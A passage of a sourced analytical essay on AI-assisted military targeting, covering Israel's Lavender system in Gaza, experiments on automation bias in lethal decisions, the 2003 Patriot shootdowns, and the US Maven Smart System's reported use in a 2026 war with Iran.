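Some of the IDF's answers are compatible with the officers' claims. An air force can use mostly guided bombs and still drop unguided ones on junior operatives. The IDF also described its directives rather than the practice the officers described. But several officers said the army had dropped the requirement to examine the intelligence, which directly contradicts the IDF.

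The IDF's claim that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" is the hardest to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the commander of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Col. Yoav", described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranks the results. He said that the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. Abraham obtained a recording of the lecture and the slides. Yoav may have been describing a system that preceded Lavender, and he insisted that people make the decisions, but the system he described was plainly making predictions.

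Four days after the investigation appeared, the IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to gather and analyse information, UPI (2024) reported. That June the military published a longer explanation, saying that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not seem to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides disagree mainly about how much people examined those targets.

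The officers' accounts also conflict with one another. The sources said that automatic use of Lavender's lists began about two weeks into the war, and one said that tens of thousands of people entered the tracking systems some weeks later. Another officer, "E.", said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. The officers may have served in different units or remembered different phases of the campaign. Until someone resolves these differences, nobody can work out how many people died because Lavender marked them.

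### The choices that commanders made

The army, not Lavender, set the limit on how many civilians an attack could kill. The officers said that the army had previously allowed no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. B. said that the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", and later rose again. Even if the software stayed the same, the army could bomb the home of a marked man who lived with ten relatives under a limit of 15, but not under a limit of five.

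Such limits are not unlawful in themselves, and American commanders also used them in the war against Islamic State. General Peter Gersten said that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero civilian deaths, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission. The legality of strikes below the limit depends on whether anybody weighed the harm. "A.", who worked in an Israeli target operations room, said that nobody did, and that "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice.

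Most of the men on Lavender's list were said to be junior, and the army bombed them in homes where, according to several sources, no military activity was taking place. The IDF says that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, and many lawyers accept that this holds even when they are asleep. But killing one sleeping junior fighter usually brings a much smaller military advantage than killing the mortar spotter in the apartment building, whose death might stop accurate fire on a road. The commander in that case had to weigh the advantage against an average of 2.2 civilian deaths, while the officers using Lavender were allowed to kill many more civilians to kill one junior fighter.

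Commanders also chose the weapon. An unguided bomb generally destroyed the whole house. One source said that the army did not attack junior targets in high-rise buildings because it did not want to use an expensive "floor bomb", which can destroy a single storey, on them. A family in a small block could therefore die in a strike on a neighbour whom the army would not have attacked in a high-rise.

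#### Counting the people inside

Officers relied on another program to estimate the number of civilians in a house. It took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the proportion of the neighbourhood thought to have fled. If that was half, a house of ten people counted as five. In earlier wars, intelligence staff had watched the house to see who was there, but the sources said they now skipped this to save time.

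The method can underestimate how many people are in a house, especially when used with "Where's Daddy?", because families often flee together. Suppose half the families in a street leave, so that half the houses are empty and the rest contain ten people each. The program would estimate five people per house, which is wrong for every house. The officers bombed houses to which the target had just returned, and those are more likely to be full. With a limit of five, the estimate would permit a strike that killed ten, or more if displaced relatives had moved in.

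According to the sources, the army also stopped checking how many people its strikes on junior targets had killed and whether the target was among them. Ronald Arkin's prototype, by contrast, compared actual damage with expected damage and restricted the robot's weapons when the damage was worse than expected. Without such checks, an error in the estimates could go unnoticed through thousands of attacks.

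B.'s argument for the software resembles Arkin's. He trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." He had a point about the soldier, but other officers described an atmosphere of revenge in the army, and "D." thought that the casualty policy had an element of revenge. Although the software felt no anger, the people who decided how many of the family in a house could die may well have been angry at them, and the software applied that decision to everyone on the list.

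### Whether the policy needed the software

This suggests that the policy was the main cause of the deaths and that the software only contributed. The strongest evidence is that many civilians also died under the same policy in strikes that did not rely on Lavender. One source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. Israeli intelligence did not need a Lavender score to identify him. Two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. According to an account in the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to "bring down buildings".

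Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, uses the same conversation to argue the opposite. He argues that the government wanted destruction on a scale that the army's procedures could not sustain, and that AI enabled the army to carry it out. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. He adds that the software made mass bombing look like thousands of separate decisions, each of which a lawyer could defend.

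One way to test these claims is to imagine a different policy with the same software. If the army had allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on junior operatives, Lavender would still have produced 37,000 names, but officers could not have bombed most of those men at home with their families. They might have used the list to choose whose phones to monitor. Far fewer civilians would have died in these strikes, so the policy clearly mattered.

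Ben Daniel is right that killing junior operatives in their homes depended on the software. B. said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked these operatives and did not know who they were. Under the same policy but without Lavender and the tracking programs, the army could not have found thousands of them at home within weeks. Ben Daniel's claim that Israel could not have killed on this scale without these tools is harder to support, because Netanyahu had asked for buildings as targets, not junior operatives, and air forces have destroyed cities without AI many times.

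His point about separate decisions is better. A limit on civilian deaths per strike does not limit the total. A limit of 15, applied to all 37,000 people on the list, would permit 555,000 civilian deaths, almost a quarter of Gaza's population. Nobody claims that the army intended or carried out anything like this, since many people on the list were never attacked and many houses held fewer civilians. But a rule written when the army had a few dozen human targets permits far more deaths in total when it has tens of thousands. Commanders who approved each strike separately may never have had to decide whether the total was acceptable.

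The number of targets left officers little time for judgement because commanders also demanded speed. B. said that superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, similarly concludes that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. "C.", who used several of the programs, said that officers didn't mind if a strike fell through, because they had "another 36,000 waiting". A list that long could have made officers more careful, since they could have dropped every doubtful case and still had plenty to do.

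Abraham told Democracy Now! that the targeting systems, together with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, had led to the deaths of entire families. This fits his evidence better than blaming either the systems or the policy alone. On this account, commanders are still mainly responsible, including for the decision to use software in this way.

### The UN's response

On 5 April 2024, two days after the investigation appeared, António Guterres said he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets in densely populated areas. He objected to leaving any part of life-and-death decisions to "the cold calculation of algorithms". This objection goes further than the treaty he has asked for. The bans he proposed concern weapons that attack without human control, whereas in Gaza an officer approved each strike. His objection would also apply to software that only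 ranks suspects, even if an officer carefully checked every name.

UN special rapporteurs condemned the use of Lavender and the Gospel that month, according to OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). They linked the systems to the destruction of homes and infrastructure, but their statement made the claim about AI conditional on the reports proving true. Ben Saul, the rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, likewise said that killing 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative could amount to war crimes "if true", as The Business Standard's *Israel accused of ‘AI-assisted genocide’ in Gaza* reported.

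In November 2024, a General Assembly committee that investigates Israel's conduct in the occupied territories criticised, without conditions, AI-assisted targeting "with minimal human oversight". It said that the use of such targeting with heavy bombs showed disregard for the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The committee had no access to the software or its records, because Israel does not cooperate with the committee. In September 2025, a commission of inquiry that reports to the Human Rights Council concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. That conclusion concerns the war as a whole and does not establish how officers used Lavender.

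### What later reporting has confirmed

*The Guardian* also published an article about Lavender in April 2024, but +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so the article did not independently confirm them. That September, Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the tools using published material, including Israeli military sources. It described how the tools probably worked and why phone data is a poor guide to a person's location, but it could not document when, where or how extensively the army had used them.

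The limit of 20 civilian lives per strike has the best independent support and is much better established than the 20-second check, which still rests mainly on B's account. In December 2024 *The New York Times*, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to that many civilian lives in a strike. The newspaper also found that the army had used crude estimates of how many civilians were in a building and often failed to review strikes afterwards. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement but said that they remained lawful.

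In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after finding support for parts of a *Guardian* report that Unit 8200 had stored huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The finding makes it more believable that the army had enough data to score most of the population, but it does not show that Lavender used those calls.

In January 2026, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000 deaths in Gaza, after routinely disputing the health ministry's figures during the fighting. Nobody has established how many of those people died in strikes on Lavender's targets. According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families. That is consistent with the bombing of family homes, but the targets could have come from Lavender, Habsora or an ordinary informer.

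The newest testimony comes from a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, who interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The directors describe the film in +972 Magazine's *NAZA* (2026). The title is the army's acronym for collateral damage. According to News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026), the soldiers again described AI systems that found large numbers of suspected junior Hamas members, whom the army then bombed at home at night. The directors had already published some of the testimony in their reporting, so the film adds less independent evidence than 24 new interviews would.

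The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the film for not verifying the testimony independently or giving the IDF a chance to respond. It adds that the witnesses discuss different subjects, so they do not all corroborate one another. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* objects that intelligence officers produce estimates and do not make the final decision to strike. *The Guardian*, which produced the film, replied that some participants were involved in final authorisation.

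The objection about final decisions has some force, because a later officer could have caught some of B.'s mistakes, but that officer would have needed a reason to recheck the target's identity. If the file recorded only that the software had marked a man and that someone had confirmed he was male, even a senior commander could not have learned from it that the phone now belonged to the man's brother.

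Legal criticism depends on the same disputed facts. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak say that Lavender violates IHL. If the officers described the procedure correctly, the case is strong, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and the army had time to do more. If analysts examined each person independently, as the IDF maintains, critics would have to show that those examinations were inadequate.

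The IDF could settle much of this from its own records. Software like Lavender runs on computers far from the target, so a strike doesn't destroy the data, as it may with an exploding drone. The army's servers probably still hold the scores, the thresholds and the times at which officers approved each name. An inquiry could compare 1,000 approvals with what officers knew about each person at the time, and find out how long they spent on each name and how often they rejected one. No outside investigator is known to have seen those records.

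## Experiments on whether people overrule a machine's advice to kill

People in experiments are free to question a machine's advice, unlike B., the Israeli officer whose orders did not require him to question Lavender. They may show automation bias, either by following wrong advice or by failing to act because the machine gave no warning. They may also show algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Automation bias can kill civilians when the machine wrongly recommends a strike, and algorithm aversion can do so when it rightly advises against one.

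### A simulated drone strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone. Alan Wagner, a co-author, had helped design Ronald Arkin's responsibility advisor.

The drone visited 12 places. At each one, the screen flashed eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde (~) for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its own opinion, the participant answered again, and then the participant chose whether to fire a missile.

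The robot did not analyse the photographs, but contradicted half of the participants' first answers and agreed with the other half, regardless of whether the answers were right. Participants did not know this and received no feedback on their performance during the task. The robot warned them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

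| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed the decision on killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

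In the second experiment, people were right less than half the time when the robot disagreed with them. Because it disagreed only half the time, its advice reduced their accuracy over the whole task by less, roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

People changed their answers mainly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had initially been 66 per cent confident on average, while those who changed it had been 49 per cent confident. Participants were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally", which suggests that they disliked killing even in a simulation. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid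 that talked and gestured.

Deferring to the robot was less foolish than it looks from these figures. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should usually defer to an adviser who is right more often, and participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They were also unlikely to discover that it was guessing, because it contradicted them in six of the 12 trials, and a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have contradicted a typical student in about four. Their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was good at the task.

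The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they do not show that people yield to machines more than to a confident colleague. The participants were untrained, and they could not look at the photograph's symbol again, whereas an officer can often ask for more footage. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military targeting. The results are therefore no reason to expect officers to give way in two-thirds of disagreements. But most participants did not resist random advice, even though they could take as long as they liked over their answers and had heard a warning about errors and a reminder that children might die.

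### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who had surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, worked with Lauren Kahn on a larger experiment comparing human and machine advisers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

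Participants changed 23 per cent of the answers on which they received advice. Random advice would have contradicted them about half the time, so they probably changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

People's reliance on the AI varied with their general background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed about 20 per cent of their answers after AI advice, those with a moderate background changed 25 per cent, and those with the most changed 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

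The fall at the top is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, which had no time limit. That is barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to take advice from almost anybody.

#### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after a statistical adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The paper's headline figures are lower, at 3.9 and 9.0 per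 cent, apparently because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make under-reliance much more common than over-reliance. This is hard to accept. It means cadets rejected correct advice in 229 of 516 rounds. If the AI was right in about half of the 516, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten of those rounds, although they had identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly during practice. The count probably includes rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to reject.

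### Soldiers who distrusted or ignored the software

The largest study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), found a different kind of under-reliance. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

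Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information about the target removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He adds that this is a single study with clear limitations, and that scholars have often assumed such bias without testing for it.

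His criticism of other scholars is fair, but people can trust software less than they trust a person and still trust it too much. Suppose officers ought to approve 30 of 100 proposed strikes. If they approve 60 when an analyst proposes them and 50 when software does, they trust the analyst more but still approve 20 too many of the software's strikes. The study also doesn't contradict B.'s account of Lavender, since he was following orders. Kahn and colleagues write that if an army's procedures require people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote the procedures are at fault.

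An Australian experiment found that a machine's advice, whether right or wrong, made no detectable difference to people's decisions to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainee officers video clips in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. The stranger might be holding a rifle or a camera, for example. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot by clicking a mouse. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels that imitated the output of recognition software.

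A study of this size could miss a modest effect. Still, the contrast with Holbrook's students makes sense, because the trainees could see for themselves whether the man had a rifle, while the students had only a fading memory of a symbol. Many real decisions are more like the students' task. An officer reviewing a name from Lavender cannot see whether the person is a militant, and has only phone records and other traces that the software has already interpreted.

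#### Advice on a moral question

An aircraft is either friendly or not, but people often disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians is "excessive". In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested advice on the second kind of question. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a talking robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

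After the cadets had chosen, the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again, with 16 returning to their original answer.

The robot was therefore about as persuasive as a person, which is not automation bias. Changing one's mind after hearing a reason can be good judgement, but the cadets learned no new facts about the war between their answers, only which consideration the adviser thought most important. Every cadet received advice, so the study cannot show how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again. If commanders are similarly open to persuasion, the people who decide what the software recommends will have some influence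 over how much weight commanders give to civilian lives.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They killed Kevin Main and David Williams, the crew of a British Tornado, in March, and Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, on 2 April. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names all three.

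The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew then fired, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry. They had about 60 seconds to decide, according to a report from *The Times* in the AI Incident Database. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which presumably includes the Patriot missile's flight. It adds that the classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world.

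Sources disagree about whether a person fired the missiles. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) say that people believed the shootdowns happened in the Patriot's automatic mode. The British inquiry, which is the better source, says that the crew launched the missile at the Tornado. FlightGlobal (2004) says that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but this seems to mean that it lacked communications with other units, not that it fired automatically.

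The British ministry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. FlightGlobal lists the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors in the shootdown. The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The investigation attributed the misidentification to a failure in the Tornado's equipment for answering the challenge.

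Automation bias is therefore at most part of the explanation. The crew believed that they had a minute to live, the aircraft had not answered, and their rules allowed them to fire. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but they would have risked their own lives on a suspicion that nothing on the screen supported. Commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode after the loss of the Hornet, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. If the British account is right, that rule would not have saved Main and Williams.

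In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. If they are right, this was the opposite of the failure in the Tornado case, and a simple rule of distrusting the machine might have saved the Tornado but not the airliner.

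### What a second opinion adds

Suppose software proposes 1,000 people as targets, of whom 900 are fighters and 100 are civilians. A reviewer looks at evidence the software did not use, such as live video of each person. He would recognise 80 of the 100 civilians, but he would also wrongly doubt 90 of the fighters. How much his review helps depends on how often he defers to the software when they disagree.

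| Reviewer | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Civilians as a share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Gives way in nine disagreements out of ten | 891 | 92 | 9.4% |
| Gives way in two out of three | 870 | 73 | 7.8% |
| Acts on every doubt | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Acts on every doubt, but has only the software's data | 810 | 90 | 10.0% |

The reviewer who usually gives way removes eight civilians from the list, though he has formally approved every name. A reviewer who gives way in two disagreements out of three, about as often as people did in Holbrook's second experiment, leaves 73 civilians on the list. One who acts on every doubt leaves 20.

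The reviewer in the last row never defers to the software, but he sees only the phone records it has already scored. In this example his doubts are no better than chance, so he rejects one in ten fighters and one in ten civilians. The proportion of civilians on the approved list therefore stays the same, even though he rejects 100 names and appears conscientious. To lower that proportion, he would need a different source of evidence as well as a willingness to disagree.

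Independence also matters when several people check. If three reviewers each missed one civilian in five and their errors were unrelated, all three would miss only eight civilians in 1,000. But The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook White's Hornet for an Iraqi missile. One case proves little, but their errors were probably related, since they were all using the same kind of system to watch the same aircraft.

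In the example, the reviewer who acts on every doubt is wrong slightly more often than he is right, because he doubts 90 fighters and 80 civilians. The software alone classifies 900 people correctly, and the software with this reviewer only 890. Someone who cared only about that total would tell him to defer to the software. But his mistakes leave a fighter alive, at least until somebody takes another look, while the software's mistakes kill a civilian. The legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt also favours acting on his doubts. How many missed fighters are worth one civilian's life is a moral question, and an army that measures its reviewers by overall accuracy implicitly treats missing one fighter as being as bad as killing one civilian.

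### Which remedies have worked

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice is not enough by itself, since many participants in Holbrook's experiments and in Horowitz and Kahn's did so and still gave way. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may still help somewhat. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think harder reduced their over-reliance on AI. They suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. Recording the first answer would at least let an inquiry see how often a reviewer had disagreed with the machine and then backed down.

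There is limited evidence that more time makes people defer less to a machine. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often, but those rounds both allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Holbrook's participants had no deadline and still deferred, because thinking longer could not let them see the symbol again. Extra time probably helps most when an officer can use it to get new evidence.

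Telling people how well a system has been tested changes their behaviour a little. Members of the public changed their answers about 1.7 percentage points more often when Horowitz and Kahn described the AI as extensively tested instead of still in training. The West Point cadets paid more attention to such descriptions of their advisers, human or AI. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. This is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the "tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. A supplier that exaggerated its test results could therefore mislead an army's most attentive officers.

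Explanations also affect trust. In the Israeli study, extra detail closed the gap between people's trust in software and their trust in human analysts. According to its abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But closing the gap is an improvement only if the software's recommendations deserve as much trust as the analysts'. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding encouraged misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

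The evidence that training helps people resist wrong advice is promising but indirect. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were also better at the task, knew more about AI, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. Their training may explain the difference, or the academy may attract and select people who are harder to sway.

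Improving the software can even make its users less careful. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Airport baggage screeners can lose alertness in a similar way because they rarely see a real weapon, so some airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures. An army could likewise plant known errors among its software's recommendations, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a weapon, and count how many its officers caught. This would be a direct way to detect automation bias, as a 2025 draft in Geneva asked states to do.

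## The Maven Smart System and the United States' war with Iran in 2026

The Maven Smart System is the American military's main software for finding targets and planning strikes. The United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Like Israel's Lavender, Maven is a decision-support system because a person gives the order to attack. Its defenders say it gives commanders better information and frees their staff to think about it.

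### What Maven does

The fullest public account of Maven is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on officials' statements, unpublished documents from the contractor and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to its forces. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent programme with its own budget line.

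Maven can combine drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources of information, and it has since added more. Analysts previously had to consult separate systems, sometimes by reading printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said his people had spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

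Recognition software, known as computer vision, then searches the images for possible targets. The Pentagon's public demonstrations show what happens next:

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Draws a yellow box around a possible target and labels it | Reviews the label |
| Select | Shows the target on the map with other intelligence | Picks the target |
| Choose a weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and other weapons, for example by distance, fuel and time to strike | Compares the options and picks one |
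| Strike | Passes on the order | Gives the order |
| Assess | Shows video of the result | Watches what happened |

Someone reviewing a label mostly confirms what an object looks like. This does not settle whether the object is a lawful target or whether attacking it would cause excessive civilian harm. Maven can display where civilians are, which helps in assessing that harm, but CSIS describes no step at which an officer has to answer either question. Commanders and military lawyers may answer them outside the software. The demonstrations also do not show how carefully officers carried out any of these steps in Iran.

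#### Where the language models come in

Maven also uses Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, through a Palantir platform that lets officers ask questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also find patterns over time in thousands of objects that the computer-vision software has detected. Another tool helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

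Press reports from the war describe a more direct role for the software in targeting. Maven and Claude suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing *The Washington Post*. The *Post* relied on three people familiar with the system, according to OODA Loop. These reports attribute the work to Maven and Claude together, so they do not establish how much of the ranking Claude did.

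This would be useful to know, because computer vision and language models make different mistakes. If computer vision labels a school bus as a missile launcher, an analyst can look inside the yellow box and see a bus. If a language model wrongly identifies a building as a headquarters from 300 intercepted messages, the analyst has to read the messages to find the mistake, which is the work the model was meant to save.

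### What is known about its use in Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in a video in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said they had hit more than 5,500 targets, DefenseScoop reported. He said the tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, but humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". In April he repeated that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

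The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is an average of about 342 a day. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed.

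Officials have confirmed that AI helped on a large scale and that people made the final decisions. They have not said how many of the 13,000 targets the software proposed, or how many proposals officers rejected. The evidence for Claude's role comes mainly from anonymous sources.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab killed scores of children. Reuters (2026) reported on 11 March, citing two people familiar with the matter, that outdated targeting data might explain the strike. The Pentagon said it was still investigating. According to a *New York Times* report summarised by Futurism, a preliminary military inquiry had found that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting gave similar information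 to *The Washington Post*, whose report was carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Because Maven was already in the news, many people suspected that AI had chosen the school. In March, investigators were still examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs had contributed, but officials told the *Times* that it was human error in any case. According to Air Force Times, former military officials also told Semafor that it was human error, and blamed old data that people had compiled and that had gone into Maven. AI's role in the strike is unproven, and the available evidence points to outdated information that people failed to check. Critics who claim that reliance on AI caused targeting errors in Iran may be right about other strikes, but the evidence from Minab does not support their claim.

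A check could have revealed the mistake. Public information showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a new, separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military, the same problem that reviewers of Lavender's list faced.

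Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, explains that when the Defense Intelligence Agency's information is out of date, officers are supposed to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has newer satellite images and uses Maven. Semafor's sources did not know whether anyone had asked that agency for a review. The Pentagon bought Maven for work such as comparing old records with recent images. The software may not have caused the deaths in Minab, but a system with so many sources of data ought to have made them easier to prevent.

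"Human error" also leaves out how many targets people had to check. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the failure to verify the data was attributed to the fast pace of the war's first phase. If one record in 1,000 describes a military building that has since become a school, an air force that strikes 100 targets a day from these records unchecked would hit such a school about once every ten days. At 1,000 targets a day, it would hit about one a day.

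Checking the targets would have been feasible. If it takes an analyst half an hour to compare a target's file with a new satellite image, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. The United States also chose the day of its attack, so analysts could have checked fixed sites beforehand.

Lawyers disagree about how serious such a failure is. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the violation of the duty to take precautions was so obvious that it would be hard to deny an intention to attack civilians or a conscious acceptance of the risk. That seems too strong given what investigators had established by March. An officer who knew that the file was ten years old and did not care might fit the description, but one who believed that a colleague had already checked it would have been careless, perhaps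 badly so, without knowingly risking the bombing of a school.

### Whether the saved time went into judgement

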